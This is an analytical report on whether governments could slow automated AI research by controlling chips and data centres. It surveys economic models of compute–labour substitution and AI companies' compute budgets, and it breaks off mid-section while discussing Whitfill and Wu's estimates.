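# Can Control of Computing Hardware Limit Automated AI Research?

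## Why proposals to control AI research turn to computing hardware

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do a large share of the work, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect companies' disclosures about it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

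The worry is that AI systems that build better AI systems could compress years of progress into months, leaving little time to check what the new systems do. Chan and colleagues focus mostly on what is often called a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements made by AI drive accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the letter did not specify what those tools would act on.

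Governments have been most successful at controlling dangerous technologies when they could count and withhold a scarce physical input. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts particular chemicals and their precursors, and nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for fissile material. Such an input is a chokepoint, meaning that an activity requires it and a few parties can count and withhold it.

Most of what goes into AI research is hard to control. Ideas, code and data are very easy to copy, and so are a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are scarcer, but free societies rightly hesitate to ration them, and automation makes them matter less because an automated researcher is a file that can be copied. That leaves computing power, or compute, which people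 count in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for applying control through compute. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that policy can durably shape access to large amounts of compute, but not to algorithms and training data.

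### One idea, three uses of compute

Automated AI research needs chips to test ideas. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, proposes a change to the way language models learn from their errors. It writes the code and trains two small models, one with the change and one without, using 10²¹ operations in total. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume in one of their cost estimates that training achieves 30% of that. At this rate, the test takes about 935 chip-hours, or about 15 hours on 64 chips.

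The change helps, but some improvements fade as models grow, so the agent repeats the test at 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times the original size. This takes 2,000 chips nearly three weeks. The change still helps, and the developer builds it into its next flagship model. If that final run uses 10²⁶ operations, it occupies 50,000 chips for eleven weeks. That is the size at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government.

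The final run uses training compute. Both tests use experiment compute, which is all the compute researchers use to try ideas before a final run or apart from one. The agent uses inference compute, which runs finished models, whether they answer customers or work as researchers.

Running the agents takes far less computation than running their experiments. Chan and colleagues equate a human researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of model output, a figure they take from a benchmark on which models worked for up to eight hours. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use some 10¹⁷ operations to produce that day's output. The small overnight test takes as many operations as 10,000 of these agent-days, though the gap in chip-hours is narrower because chips generate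 text less efficiently than they train models. Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. That equals the daily output of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow a factor of ten either way. This assumes models as good as human experts that take no more computation to run than today's.

A developer with that many agents would still need chips for their experiments, and chips that are running agents are not available for experiments. This is the main reason to think that compute could limit research even when research labour is almost free. Rules that limit only final training runs would not restrict the research itself, which in this example consists of the small test and the larger test.

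### Four properties claimed for compute

Sastry and colleagues claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
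| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, and several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI. The reasoning behind them is easy to check, though.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Clusters that large need permits, power lines and buildings that satellites can photograph, and their power demand is growing. The Electric Power Research Institute, cited by IFP, projects that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030. A determined state could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Even an outsider who finds the building can't tell from that alone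 what its computers are doing, or whether they hold AI chips, since most large data centers house general-purpose machines.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. The owner can cut off a hacker who gets in, but nobody can recall a stolen file. This is a problem for controlling AI research through compute, because a group that steals or downloads a trained model's weights can skip the training compute. IFP considers such theft already possible for well-resourced state-backed actors. The group still needs chips to run the model as a researcher and more chips for its experiments, so compute controls still have some effect, but only on this smaller amount of compute.

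The most straightforward claim is that computing hardware can be quantified. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Talent is harder to quantify because the available measures, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary by field. However, an inventory of chips measures only capacity, so it does not distinguish a thousand chips that serve a chatbot from a thousand that test new training methods.

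All of this applies to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues were writing mainly about training and deploying the largest models, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. The 64 chips of the overnight test would not stand out in satellite images, and they are not hard to rent. A laboratory needs a cluster that outsiders can find if it runs thousands of such tests at once, but not if it can make do with a few. The case for controlling research therefore depends on good research requiring a great many experiments, or large ones, an assumption that the case for controlling giant training runs does not need.

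### Down the supply chain

Concentration, the last of the four properties, varies from link to link in the supply chain. The market shares below are from 2020 to 2023, before much of the current building boom, so they are a better guide to which links are concentrated than to today's percentages.

The chip supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips are made with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and are made by only one company, ASML of the Netherlands. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines may also be able to produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently. IFP calls the immersion type of DUV machine the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips.

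Fabrication plants buy these machines. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In the most advanced chips, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so a manufacturer short of memory cannot ship the chip even if it has plenty of processors.

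Nvidia designed over 90% of data-center graphics processors in the early 2020s, not counting the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The supply chain starts to become less concentrated at the data centers where the chips are installed. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts in 2023. Most AI developers rent their chips, and outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market.

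The case for control is stronger because AI chips are a very small part of the industry. The same paper estimates that they made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could restrict them without restricting the chips used in phones, cars and game consoles.

### Three control points and their speed

A government can control the equipment that makes chips, the chips themselves, or the data centers that hold them. How long each control takes to affect research depends on what the target already owns, so estimates are mostly inference.

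Governments control chipmaking equipment through export licences. The MATCH Act, which Congress was planning in mid-2026 to attach to the annual defence legislation, would have the US administration negotiate with allied governments, or else act alone, to bar all immersion DUV machines from China. Such controls take years to work, because machines already delivered keep running and buyers stock up when they expect a ban, as Chinese firms reportedly did. Once the machines run short, the shortage lasts, because a country that wants to make its own has to repeat much of what ASML did to develop them.

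Controls on chips work faster. Officials can license each sale, keep a registry of chip owners, and require chips to report their location so that smuggled ones can be detected. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would mandate location checks. A ban on new deliveries leaves the buyer with its existing chips but stops it from getting more, so the effect depends on how fast the buyer was adding chips. A developer that had planned to double its chips every year would have half of what it planned after one year and a quarter after two.

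Data centers offer the quickest control, since cutting power or network access takes minutes once someone has the authority and knows which machines to cut off. Less drastically, a government can make cloud companies identify their large customers and report heavy use. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that operators can already see the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments and operators prepare options to pause particular AI research workloads. Telling those workloads apart from ordinary ones is a hard engineering problem, and until it is solved, pausing the research would mean shutting down ordinary workloads too.

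A pause in data centers can take effect quickly, but a government can order one only on its own soil or in data centers its companies run abroad. Pausing a rival's data centers requires an agreement. IFP thinks that a reliable international agreement reached today would probably need measures as intrusive as large-scale inspections or shutdowns. Equipment controls can affect a rival's industry without its consent, but they take effect slowly.

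This ordering is a problem if research accelerates on existing chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems do all AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if returns to research effort stay at recent levels and no other bottleneck appears. Those are large assumptions, but if anything like that acceleration happened, a ban on lithography machines imposed at the start would have had almost no effect by the end. Equipment controls are better understood as a way to decide, years ahead, how many chips each side will have when controlling AI research becomes urgent.

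### What the evidence has to show

For control of compute to amount to control of automated research, four conditions have to hold.

1. AI research needs a lot of compute. There are counterexamples. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers who used no more compute than was already common. If discoveries like that remain cheap, a shortage of chips delays the final run and little else. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed: small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, yet researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones.

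2. Someone can withhold the compute. It is not enough that few companies make the chips. The target must also be unable to smuggle them, rent them in a third country, build worse ones in larger numbers, or get by on those it has.

3. Outsiders can observe how the compute is used. A rule that spares customer service and medical research while it limits AI research depends on telling them apart, inside buildings whose owners have commercial and military secrets to protect.

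4. The need for compute does not shrink faster than the controls adapt. Better algorithms lower the number of operations behind any given capability each year, and better chips lower the price of each operation. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still belong to whoever has the most compute, as long as larger runs keep paying off. That is a good reply if the aim is to govern the leaders. It is a weaker one if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, such as a system that can carry on AI research without people, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling, and the number of groups that can afford it keeps rising.

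## Economic models of research with plentiful AI labour and limited compute

No developer has yet had millions of capable AI researchers and a limited stock of chips, so nobody knows how much faster research would then go. The debate has relied instead on a formula that economists use for factories, where output depends on workers and machines. They call it the constant-elasticity model:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

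For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the importance of compute at that starting point. If α = 0.5, a 1% increase in either compute or labour raises the pace by half a percent. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. A tenth cook adds very little to a kitchen with one oven. When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes.

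### A ceiling set by compute

If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, because labour is raised to a negative power. The formula then reduces to Y = (0.5K^−0.2)^(−5), which is 32K. With today's compute, unlimited labour can therefore make research at most 32 times faster. If ρ = −1, the same steps give 2K, so research can at most double in speed. If ρ is 0 or more, there is no ceiling.

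The ceiling is proportional to compute, K, so halving compute halves the ceiling, from 32 to 16 or from 2 to 1. In the second case, a developer with half of today's chips and unlimited AI researchers would only match today's pace.

Real developers will have a large but finite amount of AI labour. The table shows the formula's results for a thousand times today's labour, again with α = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling (today = 1) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Fall in that pace if compute halves |
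|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 48% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10.4 | 43% |
| 0 | 1 | none | 31.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2 | none | 266 | 2% |

With today's labour, halving compute slows research by 27% to 33% in every row. The rows diverge only once labour is abundant. A regulator who sees how much a chip shortage hurts a company now would therefore learn little about how much one would hurt it after automation.

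The ceiling also depends heavily on α. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, and reducing α to 0.3 raises the ceiling to more than 400. The usual argument for 0.5 is that AI companies pay a lot for both researchers and chips, so neither can be nearly worthless to them. That rules out extreme values of α but not 0.3 or 0.7.

### How low the ceiling is

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues in detail that the ceiling is high. It is partly a reply to Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, which had used an estimate of σ = 0.7 from US manufacturing. This corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, which would rule out the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated. Estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, so the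 ceiling could be from about 2 to about 100.

Forethought considers such figures weak evidence about AI research. They are hard to measure, and they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Most also cover short periods, and economists find values closer to 0 over longer ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms with extra workers run short of machines at first, then invent ways of working that need fewer machines. Forethought thinks that fast AI researchers might adjust this way in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since they would have to test the new ways of working, and the tests might need compute.

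Forethought also points out that unlimited researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so a strict ceiling cannot be exactly right. Doing so would not help in practice, because AI researchers run on chips and would need far more of them to do the arithmetic than the experiment itself would.

A better argument is that AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while economic estimates describe only what happens when firms hire more workers. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but good researchers do choose better experiments and abandon bad ones sooner, which saves compute.

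The most important disagreement is over what K should measure. Better software reduces the compute each research experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training runs, say 1%. Better software does not increase the number of these, because the largest runs use as much compute as the developer can give them.

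Forethought has two replies. The first is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which is an empirical question. The second is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. But individual companies may not have faced the same decline. A company that raises its spending on a flagship model from $1 million to $100 million can raise its experiment budget in step and continue to run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the flagship's size.

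The historical record is evidence against the simplest form of the model, in which K is raw compute. By a rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after 2012, while research labour grew between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, chips should now be so plentiful relative to researchers that another chip would be almost worthless, but AI companies do not behave as if that were so. If K is instead the number of near-frontier experiments, the ratio has changed far less, and ρ = −0.4 fits the record reasonably well. The sceptic's case therefore depends on the assumption that experiments must get larger as the flagship AI model does.

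Forethought also finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could shrink experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimise every layer of the software. It supports this with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. This company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better researchers ran out at exactly the level that human researchers have reached. Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept this coincidence and maintain that the maximum is low. The sceptic has some evidence for the coincidence, since OpenAI's researchers want more chips, while the slow company's researchers could not use all the chips they had.

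Its last argument is that AI developers need only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by compute. If large experiments became too expensive, they might improve the software around a model or have models generate their own training data. The argument holds only if at least one such method can produce large improvements.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within that range matter little early in an intelligence explosion. The table suggests that they do matter, since with a thousand times the labour, research is three times faster at ρ = 0 than at −0.2. Forethought also gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could, within a year, achieve what would otherwise take at least 100,000 times more training compute. It calls the work a rough research note and those numbers very tentative.

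### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought's point about cheaper experiments leads to a different model, in which progress feeds back into both inputs. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, K_res the chips that run experiments and K_inf the chips that run AI researchers. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many researchers, then:

dA/dt = A^φ F(A·K_res, A·K_inf)

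The left side is the speed at which software improves. F combines experiments and labour into research effort, as the constant-elasticity formula does. The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose that F has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Then A can move outside the brackets:

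dA/dt = A^(1+φ) F(K_res, K_inf)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^φ F(K_res, K_inf). With a fixed stock of chips, the second factor is constant, so if φ is above 0, the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. This result does not depend on the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers. Even if they are strong complements, neither becomes scarce, because software improvements multiply both.

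Starting from A = 1, the time to reach any higher level is (1 − A^(−φ))/(φF). With illustrative values of φ = 0.5 and F = 1 per year, the first three doublings take 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and software is a hundred times more efficient after 1.8 years. Halving the total number of chips halves F, which doubles each of these times. Progress still accelerates, with the first three doublings taking 14, 10 and 7 months, but the hundredfold improvement takes 3.6 years.

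All this assumes that better software proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose instead that it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. If the inputs are complements, research effort then rises to a ceiling proportional to K_res and stays there. With φ = 0.5, each further doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before. Progress would accelerate only if φ were above 1, but then a constant number of human researchers would also produce accelerating progress, and there is little historical evidence of that.

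An intermediate possibility is that the number of experiments a chip can run grows as A^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If the inputs are complements, experiments eventually limit the rate of progress, which accelerates only if φ + θ is above 1. With φ = 0.5, acceleration would require each chip to run more than ten times as many experiments for every hundredfold gain in software.

One reason to expect θ to be close to 1 is that an experiment testing a small change to an existing design takes less compute whenever the design does. But most experiment compute is used to train models, while AI researchers use compute to run them, and a technique that makes models run faster may not speed up training. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, their number does not rise with A at all. A developer could avoid this limit by training models of a fixed ability on less and less compute, but it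 would have to stop pursuing more capable models for a time.

### Other places the loop can stall

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into links. Better algorithms and more training compute produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself if that product, plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries, exceeds 1.

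Several shortages could weaken this loop. More capable models speed up research less if some tasks still need people, or if there are too few chips for experiments or for running the models. Better algorithms raise capability less if data or training compute is scarce.

The shortage of training compute deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues let capability equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. On fixed chips, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, and capability stalls at T². Halving T would cut that limit to a quarter, a far stronger effect than in the models above. However, they caution that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their computers kept getting larger. Under a lasting limit,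 researchers could look for methods that suit small runs, so a cap on training compute might become less effective over time.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a fast-moving loop can stall. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI labour can at most double its speed. This responds to Forethought's claim that one open route is enough, since many of the routes that need little compute could soon run out of possible gains. In a test they cite, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements early, then made almost no further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

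Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback loop between AI capabilities and research productivity does not yet sustain itself. For that, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% per point over the 16 points between the models compared. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

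Revenue creates a slower loop, in which better models bring in more money and the money buys more chips. Control over chip sales could break this loop even if it did not affect the software loop.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, meaning how much work a chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. At the paper's main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ = 0.61), unlimited AI labour raises output at most sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers is spread over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

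Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each by a return that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, doubling cumulative research must more than double what a chip can do. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both are uncertain enough that the true values could be below 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

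Tadepalli recommends that anyone who wants to slow AI progress target efficiency, since reducing its return by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent an explosion in the model. This is hard to do by restricting chips, because efficiency improves through algorithms and neither of the model's conditions for an explosion includes the number of chips. Fewer chips would slow progress in the model but would not change whether progress eventually accelerates.

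However, Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so it cannot show whether limits on either would stop an explosion. It also does not cover fully automated research, and it treats better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

### Parallel work and the length of each round

The feedback model above assumed that doubling research effort doubles progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it might not. Unlike a second identical car factory, which doubles output, a second identical research team may repeat the first team's discoveries, and the repeats are mostly worthless. A developer with millions of AI researchers has to divide the work among them and combine the results. If its methods for doing so improve more slowly than its workforce grows,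 coordination can become the bottleneck.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard equation that allows for duplicated work:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

C is the total compute devoted to research, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is 1 if no parallel work is wasted, and lower if some is. With fixed compute, progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, so wasted work makes acceleration less likely.

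A λ below 1 also makes chip controls less effective. The pace of progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is the amount of compute. If λ is 1, halving compute doubles the time to reach any level of efficiency. If λ is 0.5, halving compute adds only 41% to that time, and a regulator who wanted to double it would have to remove three-quarters of the chips.

Equations like this one can imply that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date, as it does after two years in the example with φ = 0.5. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows where the equations go wrong by considering how long each round of improvement takes. A round includes finding an improvement, building it into a new system and using that system to work on the next one. If every round takes at least some fixed time, efficiency cannot become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. Growth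 can still be faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, efficiency rises from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, and each step takes the same time.

In the example with φ = 0.5, the tenth doubling would take about nine days, which is less time than a large training run takes. Unless training runs get much shorter, progress must become slower than the equation predicts before then. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the time needed to train each generation of models as one of two major obstacles, alongside fixed compute for experiments. Chip controls can lengthen training runs. With half the chips, an eleven-week flagship run takes 22 weeks, unless the developer makes the run smaller or more efficient.

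### A speed limit, a delay or a leak

If experiments are a strong complement to labour and the compute needed per experiment does not fall, a cap on experiment compute limits the speed of research however many AI researchers the developer adds. A regulator could therefore impose the cap late and still slow research down. But the cap has to reduce experiment compute in particular. A developer that serves customers could lose half of its chips, use fewer chips to serve customers, and run as many experiments as before.

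A cap on all chips would slow algorithmic progress less reliably if that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. A developer with half the chips could halve the compute for its flagship training run and for each experiment, and still run the same number of experiments. Its models would be weaker because they were trained with less compute, but its algorithms could improve as fast as before.

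If the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as software improves, a cap delays progress, and the delay is shorter the later the cap begins. In the example with φ = 0.5, halving the chips at the start adds almost two years to the time needed for a 10,000-fold improvement. Halving them once software is 100 times more efficient adds about two months. A regulator who waited for clear proof of acceleration would lose most of the delay.

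If labour is a good substitute for experiments, limiting only experiment compute does little to slow a developer with plentiful AI labour. At ρ = 0.5, a developer with a thousand times today's labour loses only 2% of its research pace when its experiment compute halves, because its AI researchers can make up for most of the lost experiments. A limit on all research chips would work better, since AI researchers also run on chips. With constant returns, halving both the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI researchers halves the pace. But to enforce that limit, a regulator would have to distinguish research from other uses of chips, such as customer service.

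## What AI companies' spending and output show

How much a chip shortage would slow automated research depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to experiments and how easily extra researchers can replace experiments. In the economic models, both are assumptions. Companies' budgets offer some evidence, though most of the figures come from press leaks, investor documents and stock-market filings.

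### Where the compute goes

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the best-documented budget. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running finished models. The $5 billion includes $3 billion that OpenAI's investor documents called training and about $2 billion for research compute. Press reports gave the cost of research compute as $1 billion after spreading it over "multiple years", and Epoch doubled that figure, guessing that the phrase meant two years.

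Epoch then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period, counting only the final run for each. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values from the middle of those ranges give about $390 million. All the final runs together cost only about $500 million.

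OpenAI spent the other $4.5 billion on experiments of various sizes, models it never released, and synthetic data (training material written by other models). These figures are rough, and those for the last quarter of 2024 are projections because the investor documents date from September. The total is at least plausible for a company that had about $3.7 billion in revenue and was losing a lot of money.

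*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
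| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

A rule that applies only to final training runs would therefore not cover about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute. The size of the final run is also a poor measure of how much research a company does. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

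If a cap on total chips had halved OpenAI's compute in 2024, the company would have had to run fewer experiments. Even if it had stopped serving customers and cancelled every final run, it would have had $3.4 billion of compute left for activities that had been using $4.5 billion. A developer that used most of its chips to serve customers might be able to absorb such a cut without reducing its experiments.

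The results would also depend on whether officials counted chips or operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because they fail, need debugging and leave machines idle in between. If OpenAI's final runs performed twice as many operations per chip-hour as the rest of its research, they would account for 17.5% of research operations instead of 9.6%. A limit on chips would cover idle time, unlike a limit on operations.

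Denain and Wu point out a way around chip limits. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that can learn this from the leader needs fewer experiments. It can read papers, hear rumours, or train on the output of the leader's models. We would then expect it to devote a larger share of its research compute to final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

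More recent totals are much larger but less detailed. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training its models. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

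Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If compute spending were frozen, after one year Anthropic would be spending about a quarter of what it otherwise would have, and OpenAI about a third. A freeze would therefore severely restrict these companies, even though they would keep all the chips they already had.

### How many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could run

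Epoch AI estimates, from the electric power capacity OpenAI has disclosed for its data centers, that the company has as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100 chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. That works out to 5.9 million tokens a day per H100, or 68 a second. At their rate of 500,000 tokens for a human researcher's working day, each H100 could do the work of about 12 researchers.

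OpenAI would use only some of its chips to run AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. That split is a guess, but if OpenAI followed it, 85,000 to 170,000 chips would run one to two million AI researchers, and 595,000 would run their experiments.

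Those 595,000 chips provide about 14 million chip-hours a day. The small overnight test described earlier, at 10²¹ operations, takes about 935 chip-hours, so the AI researchers could run a total of about 15,000 such tests a day. Each AI researcher would get one test every two to four months. If they retested their best ideas at 10²⁴ operations, they could run at most 15 of these larger tests a day, leaving no chips for small ones. With the same chips, 2,000 human researchers could each run seven or eight small tests a day.

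At the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, OpenAI would have 100,000 to 200,000 AI researchers, each able to run one small test every week or two, which is still very little for a machine-learning researcher. A developer in this position could double its AI workforce by reassigning a small fraction of its chips to run more AI researchers, but it could not come close to doubling the number of experiments it runs.

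Improvements in hardware and software are increasing the imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the number of agents the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Compute per potential agent therefore fell by more than 40%. Epoch also estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models.

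Models good enough to do this work may not exist yet. In November 2026, Epoch reported that it had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Inferring substitution from what companies buy

If AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, a shortage of experiment compute matters much less than the example suggests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this with data from AI companies. Its data set has 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

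Their method relies on prices. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research done as cheaply as possible, and can buy it as research compute, K, or as human labour, H. If the price of labour is w and the price of compute is r, the constant-elasticity model implies:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

When compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, the company buys more of it per employee, and σ measures how much more. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute relative to wages falls to about a third of its previous level. If σ is 2, it uses 100 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute relative to wages rises tenfold. Falling compute prices therefore shift a research budget towards wages if the inputs are complements, and towards compute if they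 are substitutes.

Compiling the data took a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and did not separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts gave reliable wages for some years, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps using job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. They estimated the price of compute from cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

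Whitfill and Wu's crudest estimate was of research compute. For every company in every year, they divided the compute used to train that year's published models by three, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

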